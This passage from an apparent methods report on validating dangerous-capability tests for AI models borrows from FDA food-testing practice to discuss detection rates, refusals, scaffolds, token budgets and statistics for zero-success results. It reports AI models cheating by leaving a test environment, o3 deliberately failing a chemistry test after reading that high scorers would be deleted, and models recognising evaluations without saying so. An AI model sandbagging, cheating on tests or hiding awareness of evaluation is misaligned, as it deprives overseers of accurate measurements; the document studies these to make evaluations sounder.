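Equal steps in time horizon are also not equal steps in ability. Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so a rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's analysis uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. A developer could use those ability estimates instead of time horizons, provided they came from tasks outside the test.

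Tasks at the long end of the scale are scarce. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

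A single axis may therefore put models in the wrong order for a particular threat. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes how a team at Anthropic tried to set thresholds that combined hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not defend the combinations. A developer can reduce the problem by making a separate series for each narrow capability, but this requires more known models.

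An easier way to build a series is to use one model at several artificial levels. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with instructions that fix where it should rank, and uses them to check whether a scoring rubric gives the expected order. A capability tester could do the same by restricting a model's tools or budget. The test would need repair if the scores came out in the wrong order, but even the right order would be little evidence of how the test performs on any other model.

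### A theoretical detection curve

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) derive a detection curve from assumptions instead of data. They place every model on a single scale of danger, y, and assume that no test overestimates a model's level. They then estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

Their "test sensitivity" function, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. A model at level y has crossed the threshold y\* if y is greater than y\*, and the chance that the tests detect the crossing is

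1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

If r is constant, this becomes 1 − e^(−r(y − y\*)). It has the same form as the single-hit model for bacteria, with the AI model's distance above the threshold in place of the number of cells.

In one example, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, and compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their published results. With the less sensitive tests, a model at the top of the scale has an 8% chance of going undetected. If evaluators have few tests for dangers beyond level 6, and the rate there falls to 0.1, the chance rises to about 40%. Tests just below the threshold would not reduce this chance, because detecting a lower level of danger does not show that a model has crossed the threshold.

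The formula also gives detection limits, which Bova and colleagues do not calculate. At a rate of 2, the LOD50 is 5.3 and the LOD95 is 6.5. At a rate of 0.5, the LOD50 is 6.4, and there is no LOD95 because detection reaches only 92% at level 10, the top of the scale. At either rate, the tests never detect a model exactly at the threshold. To detect 95% of models at level 5, a developer with the more sensitive tests would have to raise the alarm whenever they detected level 3.5 or above. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels for a similar purpose.

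In this theory, the POD can level off as models become more capable, but it can never fall. In practice, it could fall if more capable models were also better at deliberately underperforming. Bova and colleagues allow for such models by lowering r at high levels, which slows the curve's rise but cannot reverse it.

They also explain why they could not estimate r from published evaluations. Evaluators usually report what share of tasks a model completed, sometimes with a standard error for the choice of tasks. Because r describes the tests rather than the model, estimating it would require results on models whose true levels were already known. The theory is useful for deciding where to add tests, but an assessor cannot use it to get a value of P for a report.

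### What 11 detections out of 12 can support

The hypothetical developer of the intrusion suite has no graded series, only the 12 known positives, of which the suite flagged 11. That gave an estimated false-negative rate of 8% and a 95% upper limit of 34%, which caps P at 66%. The upper limit is the rate q at which a result this good, with one miss or none, would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

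(1 − q)^12 + 12q(1 − q)^11 = 0.05

At 34%, the chance of no misses is 0.7% and the chance of exactly one is 4.3%.

The calculation treats the 12 models as a random sample of the models that matter, meaning future models at or above the level of concern that somebody will want to release. They are probably not a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that six are recent models far above the level of concern, six are fine-tuned models close to it, and the one model the suite missed was fine-tuned. The estimated false-negative rate near the level of concern is then one in six, or 17%, with an upper limit of 58%, so the developer can claim a P of at most 42%.

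Even this lower figure may be too high. The six fine-tuned models might all be cooperative, while the next release might refuse some exercises or recognize that it is being tested. The limit accounts for chance in sampling models from a population, but not for sampling from the wrong population. An assessor should identify which kinds of model are missing from the 12 and restrict the claim to the kinds that are present.

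### When known positives share an origin

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to respond to a test in similar ways. Suppose the 12 known positives are three versions each of four base models, and the suite missed one of the 12. Counting them as 12 independent models exaggerates the evidence.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their usual correction gives an effective sample size of

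n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0.5, the 12 models are worth 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 6 independent ones. The estimated false-negative rate is still 8%, but the upper limit rises from 34% to about 49%.

The developer would have to guess ρ, because four families are too few to estimate it. A more cautious method is to count families instead of models, and to treat a family as missed if the suite missed any of its members. The suite then detected three of the four families, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 75%. This is harsh, because the suite flagged two of the three models in the missed family, but it requires no guess.

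| How the assessor counts the 12 models | Upper limit on the false-negative rate | Highest P the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 12 independent models | 34% | 66% |
| Four families, with a correlation of 0.5 | About 49% | About 51% |
| Four families, each missed if any member is | 75% | 25% |

Using only released models would not remove the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic made 14 of the 20-odd models that METR added to its time-horizon list between March 2025 and May 2026, and successive models from one company may share data and training methods. Outsiders also don't always know which models share a base, so the assessor should ask the developer to disclose the origin of every known positive. A developer with a limited budget would usually learn more from testing one model of a new origin than from testing another version of a model it has already tested.

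## Finding why a capability test misses, and when it must be validated again

A test that reliably finds Salmonella in broth may miss it in food because the ingredients or competing bacteria interfere, or because the Salmonella cells are weakened. Laboratories call these matrix effects. The FDA's validation studies use aged cells and ten times as many competing bacteria as Salmonella to expose them.

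No validation can cover every food, so when a laboratory tests a new food, it also tests a portion spiked with the target organism. If the spiked portion tests negative, the analysis is invalid and the laboratory tests the sample by conventional culture instead. For commercial test kits, the FDA asks for a spike close to the detection limit, usually under 30 cells. A much larger spike would be a weaker check, because an ingredient that would stop all 20 cells in a small spike might still let a few of a million grow.

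In a capability test, the model corresponds to the food. Its refusals, answer formatting and dependence on particular tools can all hide a capability, and these differ from model to model. A test that detects a capability in one model can therefore miss it in another.

### Failed requests and marking errors

The simplest misses happen when a model never gets to answer, or answers correctly and gets no credit. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because every request failed. The benchmark limited each answer to five tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right options. With a limit of 16 tokens, the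 model scored 81.4%.

On another benchmark, the software cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before it answered, so the software recorded no answer. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points. A third model scored 0.3% when the marking rule required an exact match, and 80.0% on the same answers when only the beginning had to match.

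Four of the 15 kinds of fault in the audit affected only one of the ten models, but they lowered that model's score by 40 to 86 points. An assessor therefore cannot conclude that a test works on one model because it works on another.

Answer keys and scoring code can also be wrong. Berriche and colleagues used an automated checker on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and it confirmed 238 errors. (The true error rate across all questions is probably much lower, because these were chosen for the disagreement.) In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading the transcripts of tasks on which a new scaffold did much worse than the usual one, a check that takes little effort and that any tester can copy.

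Positive results need checking too, because models can cheat. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. The result can depend on how the tester scores cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

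Counting cheating as failure can make a test miss a capability, even though it seems strict. An attempt in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Before ruling out the capability, the tester should close the loophole and run the task again.

### Refusals marked as inability

Evaluators do not agree on how to score a refusal. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) finds no common protocol in tests of persuasion. The paper scores a refusal as zero, which measures the model as deployed. Leaving refusals out measures how the model performs when it complies, which is closer to what a rule-out claim is about.

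Suppose the level of concern is success in 5% of attempts, and a model would succeed in 20% if it never refused, but it refuses at random in four attempts out of five. If the tester scores refusals as zero, the measured success rate is 4%, and the tester wrongly places the model below the level of concern.

But refusals are rarely random. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can work like scientists, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable refused every task in 12 of 32 task families and none in 16. The refused tasks were not significantly harder for eight other models than the ones it answered. It refused all ten first-level protein tasks, which were fairly easy for the other models, and attempted all four tasks in a type of genetic analysis that was hard for them. So the refusals were poor evidence of inability. A tester who simply left refusals out would also have no results on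 some subjects, quite possibly the dangerous ones.

It is better to test a version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. An assessor should ask for such a version, and for the refusal rate on each type of task. If the model still refuses most tasks of one type, the rule-out claim should not cover that type.

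### Weak prompting and tools

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compares a simple loop of reasoning and action with two more structured scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. A scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for the others. A scaffold tuned on one company's model could therefore be the wrong one for testing another's.

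In this study, the simple loop had a different web tool, so some of the 28-point gap may come from the tool and not the structure. This makes little difference to an assessor, since either could hide a capability. A software defect also stopped many of the structured runs. Counting those runs as wrong answers cut the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14, so the defect partly concealed the misses caused by the simpler setup.

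Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. METR compared two specialized coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, with its own general scaffolds. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code did better than the general scaffold 50.7% of the time and Codex 14.5%, so neither was clearly better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so under a tight token budget, an inefficient scaffold could use up its tokens before the model finished.

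Both comparisons used software tasks, so they are weak grounds for relying on a single scaffold in biology, or in any other field where nobody has compared scaffolds. A tester should try at least two scaffolds of different design on the model under test and use the better result.

### Too small a computing budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how a model's success changes with the number of tokens it may use. In its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. If the level of concern were four hours, a test on the smaller budget would place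 such a model well below it, even though the model would far exceed it on the larger budget.

The effect of a larger inference budget depends on the field. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a smaller comparison on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

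| Tasks | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% horizon from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points higher |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points higher |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points higher |
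| METR's software tasks, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code | 8 million to 32 million | Time horizon barely changed |
| Cybench, one unnamed model | 2.5 million to 5 million | Negligible |

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The Cybench result seems to contradict this, especially as the model had hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. But that result covers only one doubling, which is a small step. In AISI's March 2026 results, each doubling added about the same number of points, and going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes more than four doublings. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success on Cybench did rise with spending.

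An assessor should therefore ask for the whole curve of success against budget. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends applying lower limits afterwards to runs that have already finished, so that one expensive set of runs provides every point. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve as

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

which is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1. If a model scored 12% at 25 million tokens and 15% at 50 million (invented figures), the slope would be 10, and the test would have stopped far too early.

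A score that stays flat as the token budget grows is less reassuring when it is zero. AISI's exercise *The Last Ones* would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million and counted only full completions would have seen a score of zero throughout. Counting how many of the 32 steps each model completed would have shown whether the models were making progress.

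Feedback also affects how well a model scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This added 9 points when the models did not know whether an answer was right, and 25 when they did. An attacker usually finds out whether an exploit has worked, so a hacking test should tell the model too.

Testers can often afford larger budgets. In AISI's March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, the 400 attempts in the invented network intrusion suite would cost about $4,000, which is little compared with the resources of the attackers described in some developers' thresholds.

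### Models that recognize a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. A tester who searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised evaluations less often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of Opus 4.5 seldom mentioned unprompted that it might be under test, but this is weak evidence that it had not noticed.

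A model's recognition that it is being tested causes a miss only if it changes what the model does, and this is hard to establish. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates cases in which a model's reasoning treated a prompt as a capability test from those in which it treated the prompt as a safety test. Pooling its published counts gives refusal rates of about 45% for the first group and 75% for the second. When the researchers removed the sentence about testing and let the model continue, the rates were 46% and 74%. The sentence therefore seems to have had little effect, although the model often went on to write another one like it. Perhaps the prompts that looked like safety tests were ones the model would have refused anyway.

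### Designing a spike

Two controls could do the work of a spiked portion. The tester can give the model under test an easier task of the same kind, which it is known to be able to do. Or the tester can give the real tasks to a known positive in the same run. They catch different faults:

| Cause of the miss | Easier task for the model under test | Real tasks for a known positive |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests or unreadable answers | Usually reveals it | Only if the fault affects that model too |
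| Impossible task or wrong answer key | No | Yes, if the known positive can do other tasks as hard |
| Refusals | Yes, if the easier task looks as dangerous | Only if that model also refuses |
| Weak scaffold | Yes, if the easier task needs the same tools | Only if the scaffold handicaps that model too |
| Small budget | No, because easier tasks need fewer tokens | Yes, if that model needs about as many tokens |
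| Deliberate underperformance | No | No |

For the intrusion suite, the developer could make the easier tasks by starting the model halfway through some exercises, with the first break-in already done. The targets, the tools and the apparent danger would stay the same. An engineer would first run the model on these shortened exercises and choose four that it completes about half the time. The engineer would use separate software for these runs, because a fault in the suite's own software could affect both sets of results.

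The developer would then mix the four shortened exercises, unlabeled, among the 40 full ones and give the model ten attempts at each. If everything worked, about 20 of the 40 attempts at the shortened exercises would succeed. The developer could agree beforehand to void the run if 13 or fewer did. If attempts are independent, this rule would void about 2% of sound runs and about 90% of runs in which a fault had halved the success rate. Trivial exercises would reveal a dead connection, but the model might complete them despite a poor prompt, just as a weakened test might still detect a spike of a million cells.

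To check the budget, the developer also needs a known positive on the full exercises. It should not be much stronger than the level of concern. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A very strong model might therefore finish within a budget that would cut off a weaker but still dangerous one.

If either control fails, the assessor should report "no conclusion", however many exercises the model failed. The developer would then have to repair the test or use a slower evaluation in which experts operate the model themselves. The slower evaluation corresponds to the FDA's return to conventional culture.

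### Deliberate underperformance

The hardest difference to handle between the two kinds of test is that a model's performance can depend on whether it detects a test and on what it predicts will follow from a high score. A Salmonella cell's growth in the broth doesn't depend on being tested or on what the laboratory will do with the result, so a miss rate measured on some cells applies to others in the same condition. But a miss rate measured on cooperative models may not hold for a model that underperforms on purpose.

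O'Brien describes a staged test in which this happened. In a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The test shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but not how often models do so when there is no such note.

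Even a small share of sandbagging models could account for most of a test's false negatives. Suppose a test misses 5% of cooperative capable models and 90% of those that sandbag. If one capable model in ten sandbags, the overall false-negative rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or 13.5%. Nobody knows the real share, and it can't be estimated from a collection of known positives, because a model that sandbagged consistently would never be included.

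A spike would not help detect sandbagging, because a model could complete the easier tasks and deliberately fail the ones that matter. Salmonella cannot choose to grow in the spiked portion but not in the sample.

Fine-tuning is the best-supported response. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore every underperforming model to full performance. Prompting did not reliably do the same. One demonstration is unlikely to have taught the models a skill they lacked, so the recovery is good evidence that they already had it.

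Like most of the password-locked models, these models had learned to underperform through fine-tuning, so other models may not recover as well. The method also needs correct demonstrations, which human experts can produce for a network intrusion exercise but perhaps not for a task beyond any human's ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now and call for more research into whether it will keep working.

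The evidence for checks on a model's internal states is weaker. Taylor and colleagues tried them in the same exercise and concluded that no one had yet developed robust detection methods. O'Brien wants outside evaluators to have access to model internals, partly so they can use techniques that neutralize a model's awareness of being tested, but gives no measured detection rate for those techniques. An assessor can treat a suspicious internal signal as a reason to investigate, but should not raise P because no such signal appears.

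Testers can also read the model's written reasoning, the source of much of what is known about sandbagging. This works only while models write down their intentions. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI was catching the misbehavior. METR added that it could be more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

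Until there is better evidence, the assessor should state that P applies to models that are trying to succeed, and should ask separately for evidence that the model under test was trying. That evidence should at least include results after fine-tuning on correct demonstrations.

### When to validate again

When laboratories change the foods they test, their procedures or their equipment, the FDA asks for new evidence in proportion to the change. It has no single rule for modified methods, and a subcommittee judges each case. The table lists the FDA's requirements beside the most similar changes to a capability test.

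| Change in the laboratory | What the FDA requires | Closest change for a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| New food in a familiar category | A spike beside each sample until the food is verified | New version of a familiar model |
| Food from a new category | Validation in one laboratory, possibly also in a second | Model of a new kind |
| Minor change to the method | Sometimes only six spiked and six unspiked portions, with no errors | Corrected marking code |
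| Major change, such as new enrichment times | Validation in one or more laboratories | New tools or better elicitation |
| New instrument | Comparison with the old instrument, and sometimes fuller validation | New software for running the model |

After any of these changes, an assessor has to decide separately whether the test is still valid and whether the old negative result still stands, because the answers can differ.

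A new model version always voids the negative result, because the developer has not tested that version. Testing one batch of cheese reveals little about the next, and further training can likewise add a capability or remove the refusals that hid one. The test itself may need only fresh spikes if the new version resembles models on which the test has worked. If the version can do a new kind of task, such as operating a computer, the developer should validate the test again. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such abilities may need separate assessment even when the model scores lower on existing benchmarks, though it would not require this for every addition, such as a longer context.

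New tools or better elicitation can void a negative result on a model that has not changed. A better scaffold also makes the model more dangerous, because attackers can use it too. Food testing has no equivalent, since a better Salmonella method may find cells that an older one missed but does not make the cheese more dangerous. The model's original negative result may still hold for the conditions listed, but it no longer supports releasing the model without safeguards.

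When elicitation improves, the developer could try the new technique on a few models that previously tested negative before deciding whether to repeat every test. If the technique lifts any of them to the level of concern, every negative result obtained without it should be void. If it raises their success rate from 1% to 1.5% when the level of concern is 5%, the old results can stand for now. CSIS similarly recommends reassessment when a model's performance changes materially.

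Falling prices have the same effect as a larger budget. If the price of computing fell to a tenth, the $10 that AISI spent on an average run would buy ten times as many tokens. A negative result should therefore have an expiry condition, such as the price of computing falling so far that the attacker in the threat model could afford more than the test allowed.

A correction to the marking code is the easiest change to handle if the developer kept the model's answers, because a tester can mark them again without running the model. Berriche and colleagues recommend storing raw outputs for this reason. The FDA similarly allows laboratories to use frozen extracts from the original study when they compare instruments for molecular methods. The result stands if the answers are still negative under the corrected code. But if the fault prevented the model from answering, as it did with GPT-5.4, there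 are no answers to mark again and the result is void.

A sound negative result still holds when the software for running the model changes, but the developer should run spikes before relying on any new negative result. The 16-token minimum that made GPT-5.4 fail came from the service, not the model. Developers often change the model, the scaffold and the software together. The FDA's lighter rule for a new food applies only if the method is otherwise unchanged, and an assessor should be equally reluctant to accept a few spikes when all three have changed.

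A void result also matters more when a developer releases a model's weights than when it runs the model on its own servers. If it runs the model itself, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model while it repeats the test. It cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so before release it should test with better tools and a larger budget than attackers have today.

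## What zero successes in a capability test can show

The false-negative rate estimated from known positives describes the hypothetical network intrusion suite, not the model under test. The model's success rate is the share of attempts in which it completes an exercise. The model had no successes in 400 attempts, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 67% chance of failing 400 times in a row. The assessor therefore needs an upper limit on the success rate.

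A low upper limit on the success rate gives no information about the test's false-negative rate. Thousands of failures with a faulty scaffold would show that the model almost never succeeds with that scaffold, but not what it could do with a working one.

### Testing against a threshold success rate

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a hypothesis test. The tester sets a threshold success rate p₀, runs n independent attempts and counts k successes. The test assumes that the model's true success rate is at least p₀. At the usual 5% level, the tester rejects that assumption only if a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would have at most a 5% chance of k or fewer successes.

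This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the default assumption were that the model is harmless, a developer could pass the test by running too few attempts to find anything.

When k is zero, the condition is (1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, the same formula as for a laboratory that detects all its known positives. It takes 59 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

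The power of the test is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold p₀. Suppose p₀ is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.1%. A plan of 299 attempts with no successes allowed would clear this model 74% of the time. Allowing one success raises the power to 92%, but requires 473 attempts. It also means the developer could claim only that the model succeeds less often than p₀.

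Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, based on the sequential probability ratio test. After every attempt, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be at a safe success rate and at the threshold. The test ends when the results are much more probable at one rate than at the other. They find that when the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a plan with a fixed number of attempts and the same guarantees.

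With a threshold of 1%, a safe rate of 0.1%, a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold and a 10% chance of failing to clear a safe one, the steps are as follows:

- Each failure multiplies the ratio in favor of the safe rate by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.
- Each success multiplies it by 0.1 / 1, which cancels about 254 failures.
- The tester clears the model when the ratio reaches 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, and stops without clearing it when the ratio falls to 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11.

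In the sequential test, a model that never succeeds passes after 320 attempts, about a third fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan. No valid plan can clear a model in fewer than 299 attempts, because a model at the threshold would have more than a 5% chance of failing all of them. The sequential test therefore saves attempts only compared with plans that can pass a model despite a success.

A developer that tests for more capabilities is more likely to wrongly rule one out. If a model were exactly at the threshold for five capabilities, independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly rule out at least one of them 23% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each of the five tests runs at the 1% level and needs 459 failures in a row instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the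 tests by the strength of their evidence and applies a different cut-off to each, but on its own it shows only that at least one of the capabilities is absent.

The developer needs a correction if it drops safeguards separately for each capability that tests negative, but not if it releases the model only when all five tests are negative. In that case, a model with any one of the capabilities would be released only if it tested negative for that capability.

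Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. An assessor can roughly check any report by dividing 3 by the threshold. If the report has fewer independent attempts than that, it could not support its claim even if every attempt failed.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from a security company's research lab, applies similar arithmetic to eight published safety suites. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a threshold of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, has too few for 0.1%. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model that gave a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 on average would still give none 59% of the time.

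### Ten attempts at each of 40 exercises

These sample sizes assume independent attempts, but the 400 attempts in the intrusion suite were ten at each of 40 exercises. If all 400 were independent, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate would be 0.75%. If attempts at the same exercise always gave the same result, the developer would have only 40 independent results, and the limit would be 7.2%. The level of concern is 5%, so the developer could make a rule-out claim with the first limit but not with the second.

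*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger set of similar questions. For the 40 exercises in the test, 0.75% is a valid upper limit on the average success rate, as long as each attempt starts afresh. The limit holds even if some exercises are much easier than others, because for any given average success rate, uneven difficulty makes 400 failures less likely.

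An attacker will not be limited to those 40 exercises, so the assessor needs the generalized figure. If the 40 are a fair sample of the intrusions that matter, 7.2% is a safe limit however strongly the attempts are correlated. If they are variations on a few designs, 7.2% is too low. For example, if the developer had built all 40 from eight templates, and variations on the same template always gave the same result, the limit would be 31%.

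Between the two extremes, the limit depends on the correlation between attempts at the same exercise. Kaur describes two ways to allow for it. The simpler one is the effective-sample-size correction applied earlier to known positives from one family, with the ten attempts at an exercise in place of the models in a family. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from exercise to exercise. For zero successes in the intrusion suite, the two methods give these limits:

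| Correlation | Effective number of attempts | Limit from effective number | Limit from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 211 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.67 | 57 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The developer cannot estimate the correlation from this model's results, because all 400 attempts failed and the results did not vary. It would have to use an estimate from models that sometimes succeed. The row for 0.67 roughly matches METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, where about two-thirds of the tasks gave the same result every time. But correlation can differ even between tests with the same average score. NIST reports that a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but answered each question more consistently in one set than in the other.

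NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, offer a similar Bayesian framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. When the model under test has no successes, the information about correlation in such methods has to come from other models or from prior assumptions. An assessor should ask which source was used, and how much the limit changes if the assumption changes.

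The simplest solution is to write more exercises. With no successes on 59 independent exercises, the limit is 5% whatever the correlation, so the developer could bring the limit down to the level of concern by adding 19 exercises. Ten more attempts at each of the original 40 would not lower the 7.2% limit.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several trials per item and a power analysis to choose the number of items. It also suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. For the intrusion suite, that would leave 8 to 12 exercises, and zero successes would put the upper limit on the success rate between 22% and 31%. The items are split because tuning prompts on the same items used for the final result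 can inflate the score. As with leaked answers, this inflation does little to weaken a claim that a model can't do something. If the model still fails every exercise after the developer has tuned the prompts on them, those failures should count too.

Whatever the design, the test report has to state what it counted as one trial. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful. When a human expert adapts each probe to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 probes.

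The usual formula for a margin of error also fails here. It calculates the margin from the variation in the results, so with no successes it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) is a position paper on this problem.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that, with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contains the true score only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For zero successes in 40, the one-sided Wilson upper limit is 6.3% and the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is 7.0%, both slightly below the exact limit of 7.2%.

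### What a persistent user could achieve

A real user can try many more times than the tester did. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k. The table applies this formula to the two limits to show the highest chance of success that the developer's 400 failures do not rule out.

| Attempts by the user | All attempts independent | Attempts at one target always agree, user keeps to one target | Attempts at one target always agree, user tries a new target each time |
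|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 100 | 53% | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 7.2% | practically 100% |

The 0.75% limit gives less assurance than the 7.2% limit against someone who attacks the same target 100 times, even though it is lower. The 7.2% limit gives almost no assurance against someone who will accept any of 100 targets. The definition of a level of concern should therefore include how many attempts the attacker can make and whether they need a particular target.

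As a rule of thumb, failures in n independent attempts offer little reassurance about a user who makes n attempts, because the upper limit on that user's chance of success is 95%. To show that a user with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the developer would have to show a success rate below 0.051% per attempt, which takes 5,841 failures in a row. At the $10 per run that AISI paid for its large-budget tests, these attempts would cost about $58,000. A frontier developer could afford that but might not have enough different exercises.

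An average success rate alone cannot predict how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose two models both succeed in 0.5% of attempts on average. If one has a 0.5% success rate on every exercise, it has a 39% chance of solving any given exercise within 100 attempts. If the other succeeds half the time on 1% of exercises and never on the rest, 100 attempts at each exercise will solve only that 1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows more generally that the gains from repetition depend on how many problems have success rates just above zero, which are the problems where ten failed attempts are least informative.

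### Forecasting rare successes from small samples

Some researchers try to predict rare successes without running every attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses about 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict success within 10 to 1,000 attempts, and checks the predictions against 10,000 further attempts per problem.

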